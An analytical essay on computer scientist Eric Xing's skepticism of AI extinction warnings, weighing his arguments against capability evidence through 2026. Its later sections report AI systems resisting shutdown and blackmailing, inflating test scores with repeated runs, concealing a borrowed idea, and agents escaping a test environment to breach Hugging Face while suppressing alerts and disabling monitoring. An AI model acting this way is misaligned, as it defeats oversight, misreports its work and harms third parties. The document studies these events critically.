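# Eric Xing's skepticism of AI extinction warnings

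## Who Eric Xing is and what he has said about extinction risk

Eric Xing is a Chinese-American computer scientist and the president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi. His field is machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and his university trains its own large AI models. Since 2021 he has argued in interviews, essays and panel discussions that warnings of human extinction from AI rest on unsound reasoning and push governments toward bad regulation. He accepts that AI can cause harm, but disputes the specific forecast that AI systems could escape human control and end humanity.

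Researchers who study existential risk define it as the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's people would not qualify if the survivors could rebuild. In *The RenAIssance*, an op-ed for the World Economic Forum, Xing (2023) uses the term more loosely, giving climate change, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and COVID-19 as examples of actual existential threats. Humanity survived the bombings and the pandemic, so he is comparing a forecast of extinction with smaller disasters.

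Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of them. In the usual warning, developers reach AGI, AGI speeds up the development of superintelligence, and the superintelligence pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot stop it from pursuing. Xing calls the term AGI ambiguous, and he has used it loosely himself. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week*, a conversation at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he described the AGI that some people expect within half a year as "a supreme intelligence that is way better than human intelligence," which most people in the field would call superintelligence.

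When Xing talks about the limits of today's AI, he usually means large language models, which are trained to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and most AI agents run on these models. He contrasts language models with world models, which simulate how an environment changes in response to actions so that an agent can plan. He also denies that current systems have agency, the capacity to hold goals and act on them without being told each step.

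### The dispute of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories worried about propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control over civilization, among other risks. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not pause.

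In May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority," alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not describe how extinction might happen or estimate its probability. Disagreement soon came from within the field. A week later, *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of the education company DeepLearning.AI, expressed respect for the signatories and bafflement at their claim.

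Governments took up the subject at the start of November, when Britain hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Heads of government were now discussing a risk that had worried mostly specialists eight months earlier. Xing's op-ed appeared ten days after the summit closed.

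### From Carnegie Mellon to Abu Dhabi

Xing studied at Tsinghua University, then earned a doctorate in molecular biology and biochemistry at Rutgers and a second in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, according to his World Economic Forum author page. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist now at Columbia University, recruited him to his first faculty post, at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Columbia Engineering. He has been a professor there since 2004, working on statistical machine learning, computing systems for training large models, and computational biology. He also founded Petuum, a company selling AI development platforms to industry, which had raised more than $120 million by 2020.

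MBZUAI (2020) announced Xing's appointment on 29 November 2020. The university had been founded in October 2019 and had not yet taught any students. Sultan Al Jaber, the minister of industry and advanced technology of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), chaired its board. Xing told Ian Krietzberg, host of the podcast *The Deep View: Conversations*, that he had taken a year to decide. He arrived in Abu Dhabi one day before the first class began and gave the opening speech over Zoom from a borrowed room. The university then had fewer than a dozen faculty members.

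Xing's post is partly diplomatic. MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (2024) describes the university's role in the UAE's AI strategy as creating a neutral platform for international work. A year later, Xing described the country to *Fortune* reporter Goldman as a "strong island" of alignment with the United States, and the university as an "ambassador center" for American research norms. Goldman's article, *What Eric Xing's Abu Dhabi project says about the next phase of AI power* (2025), calls MBZUAI public and state-funded and quotes Xing's description of it as "Bell Labs plus a university," a reference to the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T.

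As part of that laboratory work, MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models, which Xing founded, trains language models from scratch and publishes them as open source. Anyone may download and use an open-source model's weights, the numbers set by training, and some developers also publish the training data and code. The institute's LLM360 project aims to publish all of these so that other researchers can reproduce its results, "good and bad," as Xing put it to Krietzberg. Its newest family, K2 Horizon, has six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. Xing (2026) reports in *K2-Horizon* that they lead or compete with strong open models of their size on coding and on tasks that require a model to act in several steps. Four of the six share a training corpus of 22 trillion tokens, the short pieces into which language models divide text.

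Xing is also co-founder and chief scientist of GenBio AI, a company that builds world models of living cells for drug discovery, so he has a commercial interest in AI's progress. He also leads a state-funded institution that makes the kind of system whose dangers are in dispute, and he promotes the kind of open publication that some proposed rules would restrict. These facts are relevant to judging his views, but they do not show that he is wrong. The laboratory heads who signed the extinction statement also had commercial interests, and Xing's job gives him direct experience of how developers train these models and how the models fail.

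### The record from 2021 to 2026

His earliest widely circulated remarks on the subject date from July 2021, before ChatGPT. Wired Middle East's *The head of Abu Dhabi's AI university wants to defuse a tech 'atomic bomb'* (2021) quotes him on "monster models" such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and which its builders could not explain: "We actually don't know what's going to happen in many cases, which is dangerous." He feared, for instance, that an opaque system in a power plant might give crazy recommendations that nobody noticed until an industrial accident followed. But the same article reports that he believed the machine uprising of the *Terminator* films was technically impossible for at least the next few hundred years. That figure is the magazine's paraphrase, and he may have put it less firmly.

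The two opinions are in tension, since someone who does not know what large models learn has little basis for forecasting several centuries ahead. Xing reconciled them by separating error from intent. He feared the unpredictability of a faulty machine. When a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, he said, people call it an accident because some line of code went wrong, and they do not say that the car meant to kill.

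In 2023 Xing opposed the pause proposed in the March letter. He later gave Krietzberg a general reason for leaving basic research alone: with scientific creativity, "once you shut it down, the cost is too big to bear." His sharpest words came in November 2023 in *The RenAIssance*, where he wrote of "ludicrous 'existential risks'" and compared the threat to science fiction, naming HAL-9000 and Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *Terminator*. He judged the advances that an extinction scenario would require "likely impossible." He also accused "AI doomers" of panicking the public and governments, "as recently seen at Bletchley," and claimed that the regulation then under discussion served to protect large technology companies' profits from open-source competitors. A longer version, *The 21st century RenAIssance*, opens with the British summit, and in it Xing complains that sensational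 voices risk drowning out academic researchers.

Xing cited scenarios from an Oxford Union debate as an example of the warnings he was answering. In them, AI makes vegetation emit poisonous gas or finds a way to deplete the sun's energy. The signatories of the May statement had not committed themselves to any such mechanism, and both scenarios are easy to dismiss without addressing the claim that a system much more capable than people might be hard to control. Xing also argues against that claim in the op-ed, citing the limits of technological growth and the human controls around AI, and these arguments do not depend on the Oxford examples.

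The Deep View interview is undated, but Xing most likely gave it in the autumn of 2024. He mentions having tested "the latest strawberry," the nickname of the reasoning model that OpenAI released as o1 in September 2024. He also says he would not be surprised if a language model soon won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a standard that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached in July 2025. He must therefore have been speaking between those dates.

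By then he was arguing more patiently. He listed among the public's misperceptions the idea of AI as a creature that "could spin out of control from human hands," and said it was premature to say whether AI carried the risks that people feared. He recalled debating with a colleague whether a video-generating system trained on wildlife films would also learn a predator's will to kill. "Nobody actually knows, at least at this point," he said. He acknowledged one danger from an out-of-control system, that it might keep training itself and use enormous amounts of energy, and he wanted a person to be able to switch such a system off. He now treated harmful intent in machines as an unanswered question rather than a category mistake, as he had in 2021, but he was still unconvinced that a capable system would become a malicious one.

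In Goldman's account of their July 2025 conversation, Xing discusses open research, his view that "there is no AI war" between the United States and China, and his impatience with companies that present "pretty video generators" as world models. Extinction does not come up. The subject came up again at Davos in January 2026, where he sat on a panel with Bengio, the computer scientist Yejin Choi and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the 'next phase of intelligence' at Davos* (2026) gives the fullest version of his remarks, though it probably presents them in their best light because MBZUAI is his own university.

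On the panel, Xing ranked four kinds of intelligence from lowest to highest. The lowest is the limited, bookish kind that language models have. Next is physical intelligence, which a hiker needs when snow has covered the path, and then social intelligence, the ability to divide work with others and know one's own limits. The highest is what he called philosophical intelligence, in which a model would be curious about the world and investigate it without being asked. He said this level is "probably where many people are concerned," because signs of identity and agency would start to appear there. He added, "But we are very far from there." He also said that software can do physical harm only by getting past many checkpoints, by which he means points where people, institutions or physical limits can stop it.

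In March 2026 Xing was a guest on *DataFramed*, a podcast about data and AI. He then talked to the *Washington Post* about world models, drug design, and why nobody learns to swim from a book. MBZUAI's *Beyond language* (2026) summarized that interview at the end of April.

Xing called the extinction risk "ludicrous" in the op-ed. His phrase at Davos was "very far from there," which referred to AI with identity and agency rather than to extinction itself. The two remarks therefore address different questions, but they also differ in how they treat the risk. The first implies that it deserves no attention, while the second accepts that it has a precondition and raises the question of how distant that is. Some of the change surely comes from the setting, because scorn suits an op-ed better than a panel with Bengio on it. Xing's underlying argument changed less. He had already written in 2023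 that AI is mostly digital and that people have many chances to intervene before it does harm, and he made the same case at Davos.

Xing's latest dated remarks to the press are from 3 September 2026, when the institute released K2 Horizon. He told Reuters, in *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), that he wanted to show policymakers that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive." The following week Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, announced his resignation. He said he was leaving in part because the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the probability of catastrophe, which they call "p(doom),"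 at 10 or 20 percent and sometimes far higher. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could 'Kill All Humans'* (2026) reported that a former Google DeepMind employee warned on 14 September that AI could "kill all humans." Xing's comments to Reuters were about openness and came before these events, so they are not a response to them.

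## Whether today's AI could lead to superintelligence

In his 2023 op-ed, Xing argues that AI will not become capable enough to endanger humanity by any route now in view. His argument has three premises:

1. Growth flattens. Physical laws, energy supply and the limits of any given method restrain every technology, so a few years of rapid progress do not justify a forecast of endless progress.
2. Present methods fall short. There is no evidence that current software, hardware and mathematics will lead to AGI without major new paradigms.
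3. Extinction would take a chain of jumps. A model with encyclopedic knowledge would have to become AGI, the AGI would have to become a superintelligence with emotional intelligence, consciousness and the power to reproduce itself, and the superintelligence would have to turn on people and defeat them. Nobody has shown that any of these jumps will happen.

He also complains that his opponents talk of AI "transcending" human intelligence without a metric for it, and that they ignore what he calls "the obligation of scientific proof."

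### The bicycle and the growth curve

Xing illustrates the argument with a bicycle. Its inventor pedals it faster as he trains, then adds an electric motor and lighter materials. Nobody watching would expect the bicycle to fly, because going faster on the ground does not lead to flight. Xing thinks people make that mistake with chatbots when they see them absorb more knowledge and expect general intelligence to follow.

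The bicycle analogy assumes the point in dispute, that today's AI lacks something superintelligence requires. A bicycle clearly has no wings, and pedaling won't add them. Nobody can identify a missing part of a language model with the same confidence, and language models have picked up skills that no one designed into them, such as writing computer code. Developers also build new kinds of systems, much as Orville and Wilbur Wright, who ran a bicycle shop, went on to build an airplane.

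Growth has limits, as Xing says, but they may lie far above human ability. Physical law allows human-level intelligence, because human brains are physical systems that run on about 20 watts. Growth can also continue for a long time before it reaches a limit. Transistor density, Xing's own example, rose by a factor of hundreds of thousands over five decades as progress slowed.

Early measurements alone cannot show whether AI will level off below human level or far above it. Growth that levels off often follows a logistic curve, C(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where K is the ceiling, r the growth rate and m the midpoint. Long before the midpoint, this curve is almost identical to the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)), so a low ceiling with an early midpoint can produce almost the same measurements as a high ceiling with a late one.

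Recent data do not yet show AI progress leveling off. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed 13 OpenAI models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

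The cause is uncertain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer gw objects that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and may simply have caught up by applying two years of ordinary research at once. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR noted in December that two indices of overall capability show no matching break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output to work on a problem.

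Those indices do show earlier accelerations. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results they had not been fitted to, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four metrics. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a November 2026 post to the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled its pace of improvement once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. On this reading, progress comes in steps as each company adopts a new technique.

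Xing is therefore right to distrust extrapolation from a short trend, but the same caution applies to predictions that progress will slow. OpenAI made much more progress in 2026 than a straight line through its results from 2022 to 2025 would have predicted.

### Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

If better techniques account for much of the acceleration, then scaling alone did not produce it, which gives Xing's second premise some support. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127, and o3 had a score of 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers.

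Whether this counts as a new paradigm depends on the definition, which Xing does not give. Reinforcement learning is much older than ChatGPT, and reasoning models are still language models. If the change counts, the disruption that Xing considered necessary began within a year of his op-ed. Otherwise, the old paradigm has gone further than his bicycle comparison would suggest. Either way, the need for new ideas does not show that AGI is distant, since thousands of researchers are looking for them.

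Xing is one of those researchers. He told Krietzberg that new architectures and new kinds of data would add functions that current models lack. His university's PAN system is a world model, as are the simulated cells of GenBio AI. In its report on his Davos appearance, MBZUAI said the next phase of AI would come from redesign rather than ever larger models. His second premise is thus a claim about which approach will lead to more capable AI, and he is working to develop that approach.

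At Columbia University in May 2025, Xing predicted that language models would eventually give satisfactory answers to "anything describable through language" (Currin, 2025, *For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence*). He thought they were weak at things language describes badly, such as a street scene or the viscosity of water, and said that a cat is probably smarter because it has some understanding of space and time. But researchers describe most of AI research in language, mathematics and code, so if his prediction is right, language models could eventually help invent the systems that replace them.

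So far, AI models have done poorly at discovering new training techniques. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI had two leading models try to find one. Epoch compared their results with a recent method that human researchers had published and neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips and no internet access. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but it slowed training, and adjusting for time reduced the figure to 15 percent. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

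Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still failed to match it fully, so carrying out ideas was evidently a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. This is good evidence that AI could not yet run its own development in October 2026. But it covers only one research problem, and Owen and Bye also describe recent progress as exceptionally fast. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

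### The chain of jumps

Xing calls the advances that his chain requires "likely impossible" and many of its assumptions logically unjustified. The second claim is weaker, because an unjustified step could still happen, whereas an impossible one would break the chain. The op-ed argues mostly for the weaker claim.

He assigns no probabilities, but hypothetical ones can illustrate the argument. Suppose that extinction requires four steps: developers build AGI, AGI leads to superintelligence, the superintelligence has goals incompatible with human survival, and people fail to stop it. If the steps are independent and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 percent. If each has a 10 percent chance, the result is 0.01 percent. A long chain can therefore make extinction improbable, but someone who gives each step a 50 percent chance still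 has reason to worry.

The steps are probably not independent. The correct method multiplies the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

Suppose nobody knows whether advanced AI is easy to build and hard to control, or hard to build and easy to control. Each step has a 90 percent chance in the first case and a 10 percent chance in the second, and the two cases are equally likely. The average chance per step is still 50 percent. But the chance that all four steps happen is now 0.5 × (0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴), or about 33 percent, because whatever makes one step likely makes the others likely too.

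Dependence between the steps can also support Xing's skepticism. If the arrival of AGI alarmed governments into imposing strict controls, the chance of each of the last two steps might fall to 10 percent. With the first two still at 50 percent each, the chance of the whole chain would be 0.25 percent. These figures are illustrations, not estimates of the actual risk. They show that the number of steps is a poor guide to the risk without an explanation of how each step affects the next.

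Xing also includes requirements that the usual warning does not need. A chess program wins without consciousness or any dislike of its opponent, and a much more capable system could do harm without either by pursuing the wrong goal. At Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in dig.watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026), Bengio said that AI systems can already have goals their makers did not choose, citing experiments in which models resisted shutdown or resorted to blackmail. Yejin Choi mentioned the thought experiment of an AI that kills everyone to make one more paper clip. Self-reproduction would also be a small step for software, since, as Bengio pointed out, anyone with enough computers can copy it.

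Xing's own example of a dangerous system is one that keeps training itself and wastes energy. It involves no malice, and he expects it to cause environmental damage rather than extinction. But the cause is the same as in the usual extinction warning, in which a system pursues an objective after people would want it to stop.

In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would improve their scores, and transcripts show they recognized that this inflated the results. Owen and Bye could not tell how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Still, it shows that a system can pursue a higher score against its user's purpose without anything like hatred. Getting from there to a system that nobody can stop is a much larger step, and Xing's demand for an argument that it could happen is still reasonable.

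### Metrics and the burden of proof

Xing objects that microscopes and calculators already surpass human abilities without frightening anyone. But each does so only at a narrow task, and the warning is about a system that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks, including those they would use to control it. In his Columbia lecture, Xing called intelligence a subjective state and urged researchers to measure capabilities instead. The warning can also be stated in terms of capabilities, because one can ask whether a system outperforms experts at hacking, persuasion or AI research without deciding whether it is intelligent.

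AI companies have begun to propose common measures of model capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's case for using perplexity, a version of pretraining loss, to compare developers and set shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the equivalent curve for Anthropic. He also warned that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning and so did not show the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

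None of these measures defines a threshold for superintelligence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Xing is right that the field lacks an agreed scale. But poor measurement isn't evidence that AI is safe, and his own judgment that machines are "very far" from identity and agency isn't based on a scale either.

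His demand for scientific proof fits the norm in science, where the person who makes a claim normally has to support it, but in safety engineering the person who builds something dangerous normally has to show that the risk is acceptable. Bengio took the engineer's view at Davos, saying that society has to choose a threshold for a nuclear plant, perhaps one serious accident in a million years, and that AI needs thresholds too. The moderator, Nicholas Thompson, remarked that people accept perhaps a one in ten million chance of a nuclear explosion but keep building AI despite predictions of around a 10 percent chance that it could wipe out humanity.

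Nuclear engineers can base their risk estimates on failure rates for pumps and valves and on decades of operating experience. The 10 percent figure for AI is a judgment about something that has never happened, so Xing can reasonably consider it less reliable than the nuclear figure. But weak support for the 10 percent estimate doesn't show that the risk is zero.

Proof is also too high a standard for a decision about precautions. If a precaution lowers the probability of a disaster by p, and the disaster would cause a loss L, the precaution is worth taking if it causes a loss smaller than about p × L. Lowering the probability of losing eight billion lives by one in ten thousand would save 800,000 lives on average. Anyone can use this method to justify almost any precaution by inventing a small p, so Xing's request for evidence about the size of p is sensible. But it is unreasonable to ask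 for proof that extinction will occur, because the proof would come too late.

Xing seems to have moved toward this position. He told Krietzberg that scientists should collect data and predict where the technology is heading before governments write stiff laws. At Davos he said he did not know how to measure the risk and asked Bengio whether a careful, quantitative approach was the solution. Bengio answered that developers must keep measuring the risk as systems change and that both technical and social safeguards are necessary, and Xing agreed.

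### Four levels of intelligence

On the same panel, Xing ranked four levels of intelligence (textual, physical, social and philosophical), which explain why he considers the danger remote. To show that current systems lack physical intelligence, he suggested asking a video generator to turn the camera through a full circle and checking whether the original scene is still there. It often may not be, because the model does not keep a consistent picture of its surroundings.

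Xing thinks a model needs social intelligence before it can help run a company or a country. He puts philosophical intelligence last because today's models learn passively from data that people give them, while a curious system would look for its own. In his view, identity and agency would become unmistakable only at that stage.

This puts agency at a later stage than the extinction argument requires. A system can have a goal and choose steps toward it without curiosity about the universe or a sense of self. Xing's research aims to build such systems. PAN stands for Physical, Agentic, Networked, and he told his Columbia audience that the aim should be "goal-oriented agents" that simulate possible outcomes before they act. He had earlier described to Krietzberg an agent with a world model as its brain and separate components for perception, goals and beliefs. If that work succeeds, machines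 will have agency in the ordinary sense well before they reach his fourth level.

A system also does not necessarily have to climb the levels in order. Yuval Noah Harari argued on the panel that changing the world takes relatively little intelligence. He said an AI dropped into the African savanna could not take over anything, but the financial system consists entirely of information and requires no motor skills. He added that simple algorithms had already transformed social media. Xing's ranking does not show that a system with only textual intelligence is harmless, though it usefully describes what language models lack, and physical limits would hinder an AI acting alone.

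Xing has continued to distinguish "book intelligence" from physical intelligence. According to MBZUAI, he told the *Washington Post* in 2026 that physical intelligence depends on images, sound, touch and other information that a language model can't access. In May 2026 he gave a talk, *AGI Meets the Real World*, on moving past book intelligence. He and LeCun agree that AI needs world models but disagree about how to design them.

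### His forecasts and the results of 2025 and 2026

Xing's earliest forecast has held up poorly. MBZUAI's *Creating a Bolder Digital Future Together* (2021) quotes him as saying that humans are "far superior" at abstract reasoning when they face something new. The article defined the singularity as the moment when machines solve novel problems faster than humans, and Xing said that the mix of technology, policy and social needs behind AI ensures that AI will never reach that point. In parts of mathematics, at least, machines now solve new problems that people could not. By November 2026 an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that mathematicians had failed to answer for generations (gw mentions the result in passing).

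Xing's forecast that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad did better, coming true in July 2025. He had told Krietzberg that a model with a big enough memory could do such reasoning by predicting the next word. The result confirmed his forecast more than his explanation, because the contest sets new problems every year and memory alone does not solve them.

In the same interview he doubted that language models could plan a trip involving flights and hotels, and he considered running a store or a company, which he put at around a hundred steps of reasoning, much further off. Models have since become far better at long tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to complete it. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reports that the length of task recent models could complete had been doubling about every 3.5 months. That is roughly tenfold a year,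 compared with an earlier estimate of 3.3-fold. The post also plots a return to the slower pace by the end of 2026. These figures come largely from software tasks, which suit language models better than running a store does.

At Davos, Xing said that "we don't actually see" two language models collaborating yet. Harari called this "wonderful news" and hoped it would remain true. That changed in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated through a message board in an attack on another company's computers. Xing could answer that trading messages falls short of the mutual understanding he had in mind. But if agents can divide up a job without that understanding, they may not need to reach his third level to cause trouble.

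Evidence from complete research projects supports Xing better. In the test that Owen and Bye describe, Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method in its training data, but it gave up trying to reproduce it after several experiments went badly. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by building on a partial reconstruction of the method, without mentioning that the idea came from earlier work. The two models that had never seen the method exaggerated how new their own techniques were. A research project, like running a store, takes many connected steps, and in October 2026 leading models could not yet complete this one as well as people had.

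## Human checkpoints, present harms and regulation

Xing argues that an AI system, whatever it can do inside a computer, has to get out of the computer before it can do physical harm. It would then need materials, laboratories and people, each of which he counts as a checkpoint. At Davos, according to the dig.watch transcript, he compared this to nuclear weapons. The idea behind the bomb is easy to look up, but building one requires materials and facilities that governments have learned to control.

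In *The RenAIssance*, Xing concludes that AI is safer than sciences that experiment directly on the physical world, and that the risks of systems like ChatGPT "pale in comparison" with those of the gene-editing tool CRISPR. He told Krietzberg that a virologist who breaks a flask can release something that spreads by itself. If AI went badly wrong, he said, people could shut down their machines and, at worst, go back to living in caves, and "we will still survive."

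Shutting down the world's computers would kill many people, since hospitals, power grids and food supplies depend on them. Xing admitted that it would be very difficult, but he was talking about survival, which is the right standard for a claim about extinction.

Bengio replied at Davos that people can do the physical work for an AI, and that robots eventually will. Xing answered that people are subject to checkpoints too, whereas a virus is not. His answer is reasonable for people whom employers, suppliers and police can watch, but he did not address the robots. His remark about the virus also exposes a weakness in his argument, because if AI helped someone make a dangerous virus, checkpoints would have to stop it before its release, when more of them would apply.

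The protection checkpoints give also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt has a chance p of getting past every checkpoint, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose there are four checkpoints and each stops nine in ten of the attempts that reach it. A single attempt then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, but 10,000 attempts have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Attempts to build a weapon are slow and expensive, so few people make them. Software can repeat an attack for little money, so the same checkpoints give much less protection on a network.

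Harari had already pointed out on the panel that finance and media consist of information. He imagined giving a million AIs some seed money and copying the ones that made a million dollars. Such systems could reshape the economy while operating only on computers. Xing's argument is about physical harm, so it doesn't cover this case, though a financial collapse would soon hurt people physically.

### Evidence from a laboratory and from computer networks

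The best available experiment in biology supports Xing. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks modeled on making a virus. Four of the 77 people who could use leading AI models with the safety filters off finished the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had the internet without AI. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without.

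Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits Xing's view that book knowledge does not teach physical skill. Most participants failed even though the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which removed two of the obstacles Xing's argument relies on.

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. People with AI got further on most individual steps, and in a pooled analysis AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested novices with models from mid-2025, and a trained biologist with a model from late 2026 might benefit much more.

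The evidence from computer networks is worse for Xing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

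Some checkpoints did work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring caught the intrusion and that its staff removed the intruders. The agents had accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public.

Monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent the break-in, and the detection came late. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack*, one of OpenAI's models had been in Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days before the main attack. Hugging Face also did not know whose agents they were. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified them five days after the disclosure.

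Newer models are more capable attackers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network with stronger security than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the July attack, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and that Britain's cybersecurity agency told organizations to reassess their resilience.

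AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A setup error also gave the models extra access at the start. The test therefore shows what the models can do when several checkpoints are missing. A company with good monitoring might still catch them.

A network attack can also lead to physical harm. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that an Anthropic model completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 tries. These systems run machinery in factories and power plants. An attacker who takes one over needs no materials or laboratory, because the dangerous equipment is already there. Real plants usually also have manual controls and physical safety devices, and damage to a plant is far from extinction. But Xing's checkpoint between the computer and the physical world is weaker wherever people have already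 connected computers to machines.

### Adaptation and failed management

Xing expects society to adapt to AI and become stronger, as a population does when it lives with a virus. "There are some risks, some casualties," he said at Davos. He had told Krietzberg that people also develop a kind of immunity to misinformation, and that trying to protect them from every danger would weaken civilization.

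This is plausible for harms that people can survive and learn from. Someone who has been fooled by a fake video may be more careful with the next one. But people can adapt only if they survive, so the comparison assumes that AI will not cause extinction and can't be evidence that it won't. Xing doesn't think exposure to every virus is beneficial. In the same interview with Krietzberg, he supported strict rules for virology because a leak could spread.

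Harari made a similar objection from history. He said it took 200 years of terrible wars, with hundreds of millions of casualties, to learn how to build a good industrial society. People had time to correct their mistakes then, and he wanted a way to correct mistakes with AI too, so that a wrong bet would not be the end.

In his op-ed, Xing blames the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger on human management rather than technology, to argue that warnings about AI ignore people's power to control it. But people also manage the checkpoints. At Chernobyl, the operators disabled safety systems during a test, and NASA managers launched Challenger despite engineers' warnings about the cold. If management caused those disasters, bad management is part of the risk from AI.

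California is making much the same accusation against OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 over the July break-in. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes a company spokesperson as saying the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. The spokesperson also said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards.

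No court has decided yet whether Bonta is right. But if every major laboratory has the same problem, as OpenAI says, the checkpoints are weak across the industry. Xing's argument depends on checkpoints that the system cannot switch off, and Bonta's complaint also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

### The harms that worry Xing

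Xing's own worries began with the size of models. In 2021 he told Wired Middle East that physicists can measure a bomb's power in tons of TNT and would not build one big enough to blow up the Earth, but that AI researchers had no such measure for their models. He doubted that anyone needed a model with 100 billion weights and suggested that 1 percent of that might be enough.

Xing also worried that nobody could trace a model's errors. After a plane crash, engineers can usually find the part that failed. Xing said AI researchers found such work tedious and unrewarding, and were "bypassing all these quality-control procedures" to make models bigger. This was why he feared an accident at a power plant. He wanted a general theory of machine learning, like the Standard Model in physics, that would help explain why a model gives a racist answer or a car swerves into a pedestrian.

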